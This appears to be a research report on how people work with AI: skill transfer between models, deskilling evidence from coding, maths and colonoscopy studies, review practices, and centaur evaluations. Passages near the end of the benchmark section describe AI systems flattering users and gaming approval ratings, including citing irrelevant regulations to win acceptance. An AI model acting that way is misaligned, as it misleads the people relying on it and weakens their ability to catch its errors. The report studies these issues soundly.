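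| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 correct | 95 correct |
| AI and a lawyer who checks foreign currencies | 100 correct | 95 correct |
| AI and a lawyer who checks 20 contracts at random | 92 correct | 96 correct |

The team has got worse even though the AI has improved. The lawyer's knowledge of the old AI's mistakes improved the team's result by ten contracts, but it doesn't help with the new AI. She could use the same method to learn about the new AI's mistakes. If she tried it on 40 similar contracts she had already checked, she would expect to find two mistakes, both involving handwriting.

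So the parts of the skill that depend least on a particular AI, such as stating a goal precisely, are probably the most likely to last. The rules the accountant gives Claude come from the law and her company, so they stay the same when she changes models.

Knowing one's own limits should also remain useful, but people would have to keep updating when they defer. Someone who is right about half the time when they disagree with today's AI might be right only one time in fifty when they disagree with a much stronger one. If they kept trusting themselves as often, their experience with today's AI would do more harm than good.

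Designing checks may be the most durable part of working with AI, especially checks that compare the AI's work with something outside it. For example, the same test shows whether a set of accounts balances, whichever AI prepared it. But someone could use AI for years and get better at giving instructions without getting better at checking. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* recorded people's habits in 9,830 conversations, as a baseline for tracking how those habits change with new models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*, people gave Claude clearer instructions when it was producing something like a document or an app, but were less likely to evaluate the result.

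Some indirect evidence suggests that skill carries over. Krakowski and colleagues found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games, perhaps because they had learned how to get to know an engine. But it could also be that keen players both try more engines and prepare better.

In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people with software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. This difference stayed about the same from October 2025 to April 2026, although both groups improved and Anthropic released at least two stronger models. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so people who had become good at debugging with Claude in October had less use for that skill by April.

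None of these studies tested whether people who had learned to work with one model did better when they switched to a stronger one. Riedl and Weidmann found that people's collaborative ability applied to both easy and hard questions, but because people worked with a single AI partner, the researchers couldn't separate skill with AI in general from skill with that particular AI.

Researchers could test this with models that already exist. They could train one group with an older model and another with a newer one, leave a third untrained, and then have everyone use the newer model on fresh problems. The share of the skill that carries over would be:

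(trained on the old model − untrained) / (trained on the new model − untrained)

If the untrained group scored 60, the group trained on the new model 80 and the group trained on the old one 75, three-quarters of the benefit would have carried over.

### How much a head start is worth

The value of starting early depends heavily on how much skill people keep from one model to the next. Suppose people gain one unit of skill from each model they practise with, and keep a fixed share of their skill when the next one arrives. The table compares someone who practised with six models in a row to someone who practised only with the sixth. In the last column, AI becomes too strong for people to check, so the early starter goes through five more models without learning anything new.

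| Share kept with each new model | Skill after six models | Skill after one model | Early starter's skill after five more models without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1 | Almost none |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 1 | 1.2 |

If people keep only 20% of their skill with each new model, starting early hardly helps. If they keep 80%, the early starter is far ahead at first, but a latecomer who can still learn will mostly catch up. After five more models with normal practice, the early starter would have 4.6 units of skill and the latecomer 3.7.

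Practising now is therefore most valuable if learning becomes much harder later, as it would for the accountant in the first example if nobody could check her corrections. Even then, early practice would help her much only if she kept most of her skill each time a new model arrived. If she kept 80% each time, she would still have more skill after those five models than someone gains from practising with one model today. She would have almost none left if she kept only 50%. Nobody knows the real share, which may be high for designing checks and close to zero for phrasing requests.

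The claim that the skill takes a long time to learn also needs better evidence. The number of centaur games people had played didn't predict how well they did, and experienced Claude users were only slightly more successful than newer ones. Either the skill is slow to learn, or people don't learn it just by using AI. Krakowski and colleagues searched extensively but couldn't explain how people add value in engine chess, which suggests that even good players might struggle to teach others what they do.

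### If AI learns to adapt to people

Better AI might make some of this skill unnecessary. Riedl and Rosas think only the person adapts at present, by working out what the AI knows and when to rely on it. An AI could do more of this work. It could ask the accountant which rules apply, remember that she struggles with foreign tax law, and tell her which entries it was least sure about. People with poor perspective-taking would probably benefit most, because they leave out information the AI needs.

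This is a good argument against spending years learning to write better requests, but it's less convincing as an argument against learning to judge the answers. An AI that understands its user well can give clearer explanations, but it can also work out which explanations the user is likely to accept. AI systems already persuade people more effectively than elite debaters.

Developers could make this worse by training AI on users' approval. If the accountant tends to accept any answer that cites a regulation, the AI could learn to cite one whether or not it applies. She would find the AI easier to work with but its mistakes harder to spot, and would still need to look up the regulation.

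## How present habits of AI use affect later ability

The accountant will keep looking up regulations only while it seems worth her time. Cognitive offloading, the psychologists' term for handing a mental task to a tool, usually helps with that task. But people who hand over a task stop practising it. They may forget what they need to know to judge the result, and then rely on the tool even more.

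People can lose the ability to check an AI's work through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose an accountant spends an hour checking each tax return that an AI prepares. She catches eight out of ten mistakes while she still prepares some returns herself, but only four out of ten after a year of only checking. An hour of checking now catches half as many mistakes, so she checks fewer returns and gets even less practice. A more accurate AI makes this worse, because if its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a hundred returns give her one mistake to learn from instead of ten.

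A little evidence suggests that people who trust AI more check it less. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a survey of 319 knowledge workers who reported on 936 occasions when they used generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they did. But people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

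The accountant risks deskilling, which means losing an ability through lack of practice. A trainee who has used AI since her first day may never acquire the ability. That is probably worse, because the accountant remembers what a good tax return looks like and would relearn the work faster than she first learned it, while the trainee might not notice that anything was missing.

### Learning something new with AI

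In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

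People who used AI learned less, averaging 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for those who worked without it, according to results Anthropic published. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 100 trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

The difference was largest on debugging questions, which test a skill people need to check an AI's code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

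The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Time taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
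| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix problems for them | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand what they were doing averaged about 69%, slightly more than people without AI. The 12 who mostly had it write or fix the code averaged about 33%. The whole loss therefore came from the second group, and those who relied on AI for debugging were also the slowest.

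However, the engineers chose these habits themselves, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions and would have remembered more anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people. The 17-point difference between people with and without AI is more reliable because the researchers assigned access at random, but it measures only what people remembered minutes after a short task. Engineers who used Trio every day for a year might catch up or fall further behind.

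A much larger trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) involved about 1,000 high-school students. Some practised maths with GPT-4, some with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, compared with no AI. With hints, practice scores rose by 127% and exam scores showed no detectable drop.

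Practice scores can be misleading. Suppose students without AI scored 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam. Students who practiced with ordinary GPT-4 would then score 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think that AI had helped them learn.

Fan separates the quality of the work people do with AI from the change in what they can do without it:

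ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is someone's unaided ability before they start using AI. K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, including on new problems and after some time has passed, and ΔK is the change from K₀ to K₁. In the maths trial, people using ordinary GPT-4 did better work, but their ΔK was smaller than it would have been with no AI.

Bastani's team assigned the hints at random, so students' own habits can't explain why the two versions had different effects. The trial detected no drop among students who got hints, but that doesn't prove hints are harmless, and one exam can't show whether the students who used ordinary GPT-4 stayed behind. Both this trial and Anthropic's involved people who were still learning, so neither is evidence that experts lose skills.

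AI has also helped people learn. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan describes, access to AI raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they worked alone. But in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, using AI lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, and the harm was greatest among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

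These experiments point the same way as the engineers' screen recordings, and have the same weakness, since people again chose how to use the AI. The weakness is easy to see in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI's help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so some of the 11% difference may have been there from the start. (The researchers also fitted a model that takes people's initial ability into account.)

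*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their practice that they were relying on AI. Users who showed more of these signs improved more slowly, except for those on team lists for two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who had shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to do better without AI.

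The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use AI to learn more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. That fits the data, but elite competitors differ from other programmers in many ways. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so some users may appear to improve there because AI is solving problems for them.

### When experienced doctors stop using AI

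The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

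*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced at their clinics and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI.

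The study compares two periods, so other changes between them, most obviously in the patients, could have contributed. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could matter. For example, if endoscopists reserved the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even without losing any skill.

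In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Margondai and colleagues add that the study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking. They also note that two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. If the endoscopists had become less skilled, those measures should probably have fallen too.

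A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
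| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced endoscopists had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, and that practice could have hidden a loss.

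The two results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once people stop using AI. They also cite a study showing that endoscopists' eyes move around the screen less when AI is on. If people search less because they expect a machine to point things out, they may need to regain a habit, which should be easier than relearning a skill. Even a temporary effect could harm patients whose adenomas doctors miss in the meantime.

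Research on pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and others, which found that pilots who used automation kept most of their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise AI, because supervisors need those skills when something goes wrong.

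### Skills people may not need

The largest body of evidence on earlier technology is reassuring. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of those who didn't. If 20% of non-users had an impairment, about 10% of users would. The association remained after the researchers accounted for health, income and education.

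The studies were observational, so they can't show that technology protected anyone. People whose memory is failing may give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern. Benge and Scullin say researchers still need to test for effects in both directions.

More importantly, these studies measured general cognitive health in older people. Someone with an excellent memory can still forget how to prepare a tax return.

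Studies of calculators are more relevant because they measured a particular skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. The effect of a tool may depend on whether people still do the thinking that the skill requires, as students do when they decide what to calculate. Drivers using GPS can follow directions without working out the route themselves.

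Generative AI could be more like GPS in this respect, since it can do all the work of writing an essay or planning a project. Margondai and colleagues see this as a principled reason to expect its effects to differ from those of earlier tools, but they consider it a hypothesis with limited support so far.

Even if people lose a skill, they may no longer need it. Few drivers miss being able to navigate with a paper map. Anthropic expects that remembering the exact form of a programming command will become less important than understanding the code as a whole. Instead of preserving skills they no longer need, people could spend the time learning something more useful.

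This argument works best for skills that people don't need for checking the AI. A driver with no sense of direction can still tell that GPS has brought her to the wrong town. But an accountant who can no longer prepare a tax return might not notice a wrong one until the tax office writes to her client. She could safely forget more if there were another reliable check, such as software that tested every return against the law. It is hard to know in advance which checks will still work on a much stronger AI, and therefore which skills people can safely lose.

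### When a company doubles its output

Employers partly determine how carefully staff check AI's work, because they decide how much output to expect and how much time to allow for review. These decisions affect which skills staff practise.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting. It reached the target in ten months:

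| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a colleague reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a colleague commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. Before the target, 11 of every 100 pull requests got no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the target, and about 99 of those 310 got no human review, so the number without review rose ninefold.

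Reviewers seem to have run out of time rather than become lazier. The number of pull requests with a colleague's comments rose from 39 to about 65 on the same scale, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer commented on about as many as before. They approved most of the rest without comment. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, got about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

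Code quality didn't suddenly drop. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes weren't unusually common after AI-written changes. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The study also didn't test the developers' own abilities. Developers use code review both to find mistakes and to learn about one another's work, so they may now learn less about the code they are responsible for.

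The study also found that developers' output rose the longer they used AI, from about 12% above its earlier level when they started to about double that level after nine months. They may have been learning to work with it. But better models arrived during the same months, and the most productive developers may have used AI more because they had more to do. Some of the growth would have happened without AI, so the cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46% by April 2026. This company had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains.

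Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this difference, so a few prolific people may account for it. The people whose work showed the most automation had the smallest share of their changes reviewed, at under 30%, but that share was already only about half in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

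*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the changes people made with AI got no explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Without AI, core members got the faster approval and lighter scrutiny. Contributors who know the least about a project probably have the most to learn from a colleague's comments, and they are also the least likely to notice when AI has misunderstood the project.

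### When others can see who uses AI

Some workers have the opposite habit and reject AI's advice when they should accept it, partly because they worry about how they look to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. Each gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help choose who got a second, better-paid job. Some freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

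Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when their switching was private and 26.2% of the time when it was visible. Their accuracy was 79.1% in private and 76.4% when visible. They lost about 63 correct answers for every 100 switches they didn't make, so the additional advice they turned down was mostly good.

They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same job with the same AI. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had good records didn't help. Workers mainly feared that relying on AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgment.

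Their fear was reasonable. Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another and paid them according to how accurate their partner was, but they still rated people lower for using AI. Following three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong did.

Resisting AI might at least help people keep their own skills. In this experiment, workers whose choices were visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. A 30-minute job is too short to show whether the extra effort would eventually help.

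Employers who judge staff by how much they use AI put the opposite pressure on them, to use it more. In both cases, people decide how much to rely on AI for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. They would be learning how to look good to a manager instead of the skill they need, which is telling good advice from bad.

### Which habits might help later

Asking for finished answers in a subject one is still learning is the habit most likely to do harm. Approving work without reading it is probably harmful too, but the evidence is more indirect. People seem to do better when they ask for explanations or hints, or attempt the work themselves and have AI comment on it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Like other feedback, the AI's comments let people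 find out where they went wrong.

But making people do more of the work isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also described by Fan, some got AI feedback that told them what to change, while others got only questions to help them reflect. The first group had about three times the odds of revising their work, because beginners often didn't know how to act on the questions.

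The best habit for learning may give worse results in the short term. In Ming's forecasting study, the few people who used AI only to check their own guesses did worse than people who copied its answers. A student can accept worse results more easily than an employee with a deadline. Experienced staff might compromise by using AI for most of their work and doing some of it alone, like the endoscopists in the Polish study, who still did some procedures without AI. Their results suggest that this may not be enough to prevent a drop in performance, but nobody has tested how much unaided practice people need.

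Nearly all the experiments are too short to show what years of use would do. Among the randomised trials that Fan reviews, the longest delay before a test was 45 days, in a study by Barcaui with 120 participants. Participants who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied without one. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but they don't test what their users can do without AI. Fan found no sizeable study of general-purpose AI assistants that linked people's conversations to later tests of what they could do alone.

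Even that would answer only part of the question, because players' own chess ability hardly affected their results in centaur chess. If other work is similar, people could lose a lot of unaided skill and still work well with a stronger AI. But if they need those skills to notice the AI's mistakes, as the accountant probably does, losing them could make people much worse at working with it. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with different habits of AI use for several years and see how well they worked with newer models.

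## How measuring AI alone or with people shapes what is built

Developers rarely test how well people work with their models. Most benchmarks give an AI a task to do alone and include human scores only for comparison. Some researchers think this affects what companies build. If a leaderboard ranks models by what they can do without help, developers who want to top it have little reason to build a model that asks good questions or points out where it might be wrong.

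A benchmark's human score can be misleading if the people tested had access to AI. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on collaborative software projects, reports human performance as 84.5%, the average of three researchers who could use AI tools such as Claude Code. The difference between their score and an agent's is therefore not a gap between people working without AI and AI.

### The Turing Trap

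The best-known version of this argument is *The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022). In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's answers to questions could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that imitating people has been a goal of AI research ever since, and that it's a bad one. An AI that copies what workers do can replace them, so they lose their bargaining power. If AI instead helps people do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, and they can insist on a share of the gains. He calls the first outcome a trap because people without bargaining power would have no way to improve their position.

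He also thinks imitation produces less value. Suppose engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, such as herding sheep, weaving tunics and making pots. The Greeks would have had a lot of leisure and very cheap goods, but still no modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then came from new goods and services.

The weakness of this argument is that the same tool can augment one person and replace another. An AI that lets one accountant do the work of three makes her more productive, but her firm may then dismiss two of her colleagues. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines made pilots much more productive, but airlines still hired more of them because demand for flights grew so much. Demand for tax returns probably wouldn't grow that much, so even an AI that is excellent to work with could put people out of work.

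### Testing a person and an AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose that researchers make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains how these would work. The designers decide who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They then describe the performance of a team using model *i* as:

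Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the score, K is the amount of computing the AI may use, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The person alone scores fᵢ(0, L), the AI alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), and the team scores fᵢ(K, L).

A sound test measures how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, AI made people much more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. Few experiments on human-AI teams test the AI alone, and some others don't test people alone. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data-science contest in which 29 teams could use any AI tools, and the organisers worked out where AI systems working alone would have ranked. This comparison can show whether people add anything to AI, but not how well the same people would have done without it.

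The participants should also resemble the people who will use the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. But crowdworkers are the cheapest people to recruit, and supporters of centaur evaluations often suggest using them.

A software company might have two models that prepare tax returns, X and Y, and be able to release only one. To choose between them, it could recruit accountants who already use AI at work and randomly assign each to work alone, with X, or with Y, for ten minutes per return. X and Y would also prepare the same returns on their own. Tax specialists would have already agreed on the right answers.

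| Returns correct out of 100 (invented) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone | 88 | 82 |
| Accountant and AI | 86 | 90 |
| Augmentation | 16 | 20 |
| Synergy | −2 | 8 |

X would score higher on an ordinary benchmark because Y makes more mistakes. But Y marks uncertain entries, so the accountants know where to spend their ten minutes. The company would learn this only by testing the models with accountants.

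It should also count the accountants' time. An accountant with Y gets two more returns right per hundred than X does alone, but she spends nearly 17 hours on those hundred returns, or more than eight hours for each extra correct return. That might be worthwhile if a mistake could lead to a large fine. Otherwise, a firm could sensibly use X alone.

The company would have to repeat the test for each new model, including the part where the AI works alone. If the next version of X scored 95 alone, Y might no longer be the better choice, even for firms that want an accountant involved.

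Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest a similar test for programmers, using real problems reported in open-source projects. They would test teams in which the programmer works alongside the AI and teams in which the two work at different times. They would also record how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and test people without AI before and after working with it to see whether they had learned anything.

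### What trials with people reveal

In METR's randomised trial, experienced software developers felt faster with AI but were slower. It is the best-known example of a result that nobody could have learned from testing AI alone. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers had expected it to take 76 and afterwards thought it had taken 80.

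The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial also did not test AI working alone, so it measured augmentation (which was negative) but not synergy.

Another trial had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though again with a wide interval. The two trials used different tools and tasks. METR's developers also knew their projects very well, which may have left less for AI to contribute.

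In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). AI might have made no difference to either group, but METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than these estimates.

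The difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the total in the trial falls from seven hours to six and a half, a saving of only 7%.

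A reanalysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that the speed-up was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. If they judged the tasks they held back from the trial equally well, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

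METR has tried cheaper methods, but they have problems of their own. METR (2026) had an AI read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher considers a soft upper bound on the true benefit. People may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day, the chart may not be worth a day's work. In its spring survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, not how much faster they worked.

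As people come to depend on AI, their performance without it will become harder to measure and interpret. If the accountants' unaided score fell from 70 to 60 because they were out of practice, augmentation would rise by ten points even though the teams hadn't improved. Researchers should therefore report the three scores as well as the differences between them.

Trials with people also matter for judging danger. AI models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices did laboratory tasks with or without AI, and having AI made no significant difference to how many completed the work. This gives some reassurance about the mid-2025 models it tested, but much less about the stronger ones available now.

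### Benchmarks with a human partner

Some recent benchmarks do include people. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) had 45 students and recent graduates each do two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with an hour for each. The AI by itself solved 0.67% of its tasks, while people solved 18.9% (17 of 90) alone and 31.1% (28 of 90) with AI.

This is clear synergy, but the researchers had chosen tasks that made it likely. They accepted a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its examples and other leading models at most 10%. They then added tedious work to encourage people to use the AI. So the benchmark can show what good teamwork looks like when people are needed, but not how often people add something to AI in ordinary programming. About half the participants adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had suggested,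 so people did more than give the AI instructions.

The results also come from models available in July 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better models may eventually solve some of these tasks alone. They see this as useful because repeating the test would show where people are still needed.

Other benchmarks replace the person with a second AI. *HAS-Bench* (2026) varies how much a simulated human takes part, from not at all to taking the initiative, and counts the steps the simulated human has to take. *CollabBench* (2026) uses a language model to play teammates with different personalities in cooperative games. The paper also trains a model to be a better teammate and tests it with real people.

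Testing many designs is much cheaper with simulated people, but simulations could miss the mistakes that trials with real people reveal. An AI playing a programmer might not get tired, and might not think it was working faster when it was actually slower. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulations probably understate people's biases and fatigue. They would use simulations to decide which systems are worth testing with real people, and run those tests before a company relies on the result.

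### Why researchers still need to test AI alone

Cost is the most obvious reason. In the tax example, accountants scored 86 with X and 90 with Y. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the company would need about 1,030 returns for each model, even if all its accountants were equally good. At ten minutes per return, testing both models would take about 340 hours of accountants' time, not counting those who work without AI. Once the specialists had agreed on the answers, the company could test the models alone without any accountants, and repeat the test whenever it changed a model.

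Team scores also depend on who is in the team. If one company tests its model with tax specialists and another uses students, nobody can tell from their scores which model is better. An experiment can test both models with the same kinds of people, but one of the companies may replace its model before the experiment is finished.

Testing AI alone is essential for finding out what it might do without a human partner, such as break into a computer system. A person might get in the AI's way, so a low team score wouldn't show that the AI was bad at hacking by itself. Kulveit and colleagues agree that some systems, such as driverless cars, need thorough testing on their own. But they point out that tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon are tests of a person and an AI together. A model that couldn't complete an attack alone might still supply the one step that a person was missing.

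So the two kinds of test measure different things. Amin and colleagues point out that a rising score on a fixed set of tasks shows that an AI has become more valuable by itself, but not how much it adds to what a particular person already knows.

### Whether a different measure leads to different AI

The case for centaur evaluations is stronger if they would change what companies build as well as what researchers know. Kulveit and colleagues say that benchmarks steer AI progress, but they cite other papers for this rather than testing it.

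Training an AI for teamwork can produce a different AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Micah Carroll and others that used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Programs trained to cooperate did far better with human partners than programs that had learned only by playing with copies of themselves. Developers can therefore build better partners if they try, though the study doesn't show that a new benchmark would make them try.

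Some evidence suggests that companies respond to public rankings. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 model's high position on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. But Meta got that position with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked much lower. The ranking therefore affected what Meta built, but mainly the version it entered in the ranking.

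Scores from people can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and later said this had probably contributed. In Ming's forecasting experiment, people gave very low ratings to an AI that asked questions and refused to give answers. A benchmark based on satisfaction would therefore discourage developers from building an AI that makes people think, even if it helped them learn. Scoring the team's work, such as the accuracy of a tax return, would be safer because flattery doesn't improve it.

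Researchers could test the effect of benchmarks more directly by first identifying several teamwork skills that models are equally bad at, such as asking for missing information and admitting uncertainty. They could then publish benchmarks for a random half of these skills and measure the others privately. If models from many companies then improved faster at the published skills, and real users noticed the difference, that would be good evidence that benchmarks influence what developers build.

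Whether this would keep people in work is much less certain. Brynjolfsson himself says researchers' choice of goals is only part of the problem. Businesses also automate jobs because labour is usually their largest cost, and because replacing a worker with a machine is simpler than reorganising the work. The US tax system adds to the incentive by taxing labour more heavily than equipment. A better benchmark would change none of these incentives. It would help a firm that wants to keep its accountants find model Y, but a firm that wants to replace them would still buy model X.

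## What preparation would involve

People can start preparing before companies build better AI partners. The accountant can practise judging an AI's work, her employer can give her time for it, and schools can teach some of the same habits. All of this takes time and effort now, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how strong AI becomes and how quickly.

### Keeping score

The easiest measure is to keep a record of disagreements. The accountant writes down her own answer before looking at the AI's. When the two differ, she checks a source other than the AI, such as the tax authority's guidance, to find out which was right, and notes the result.

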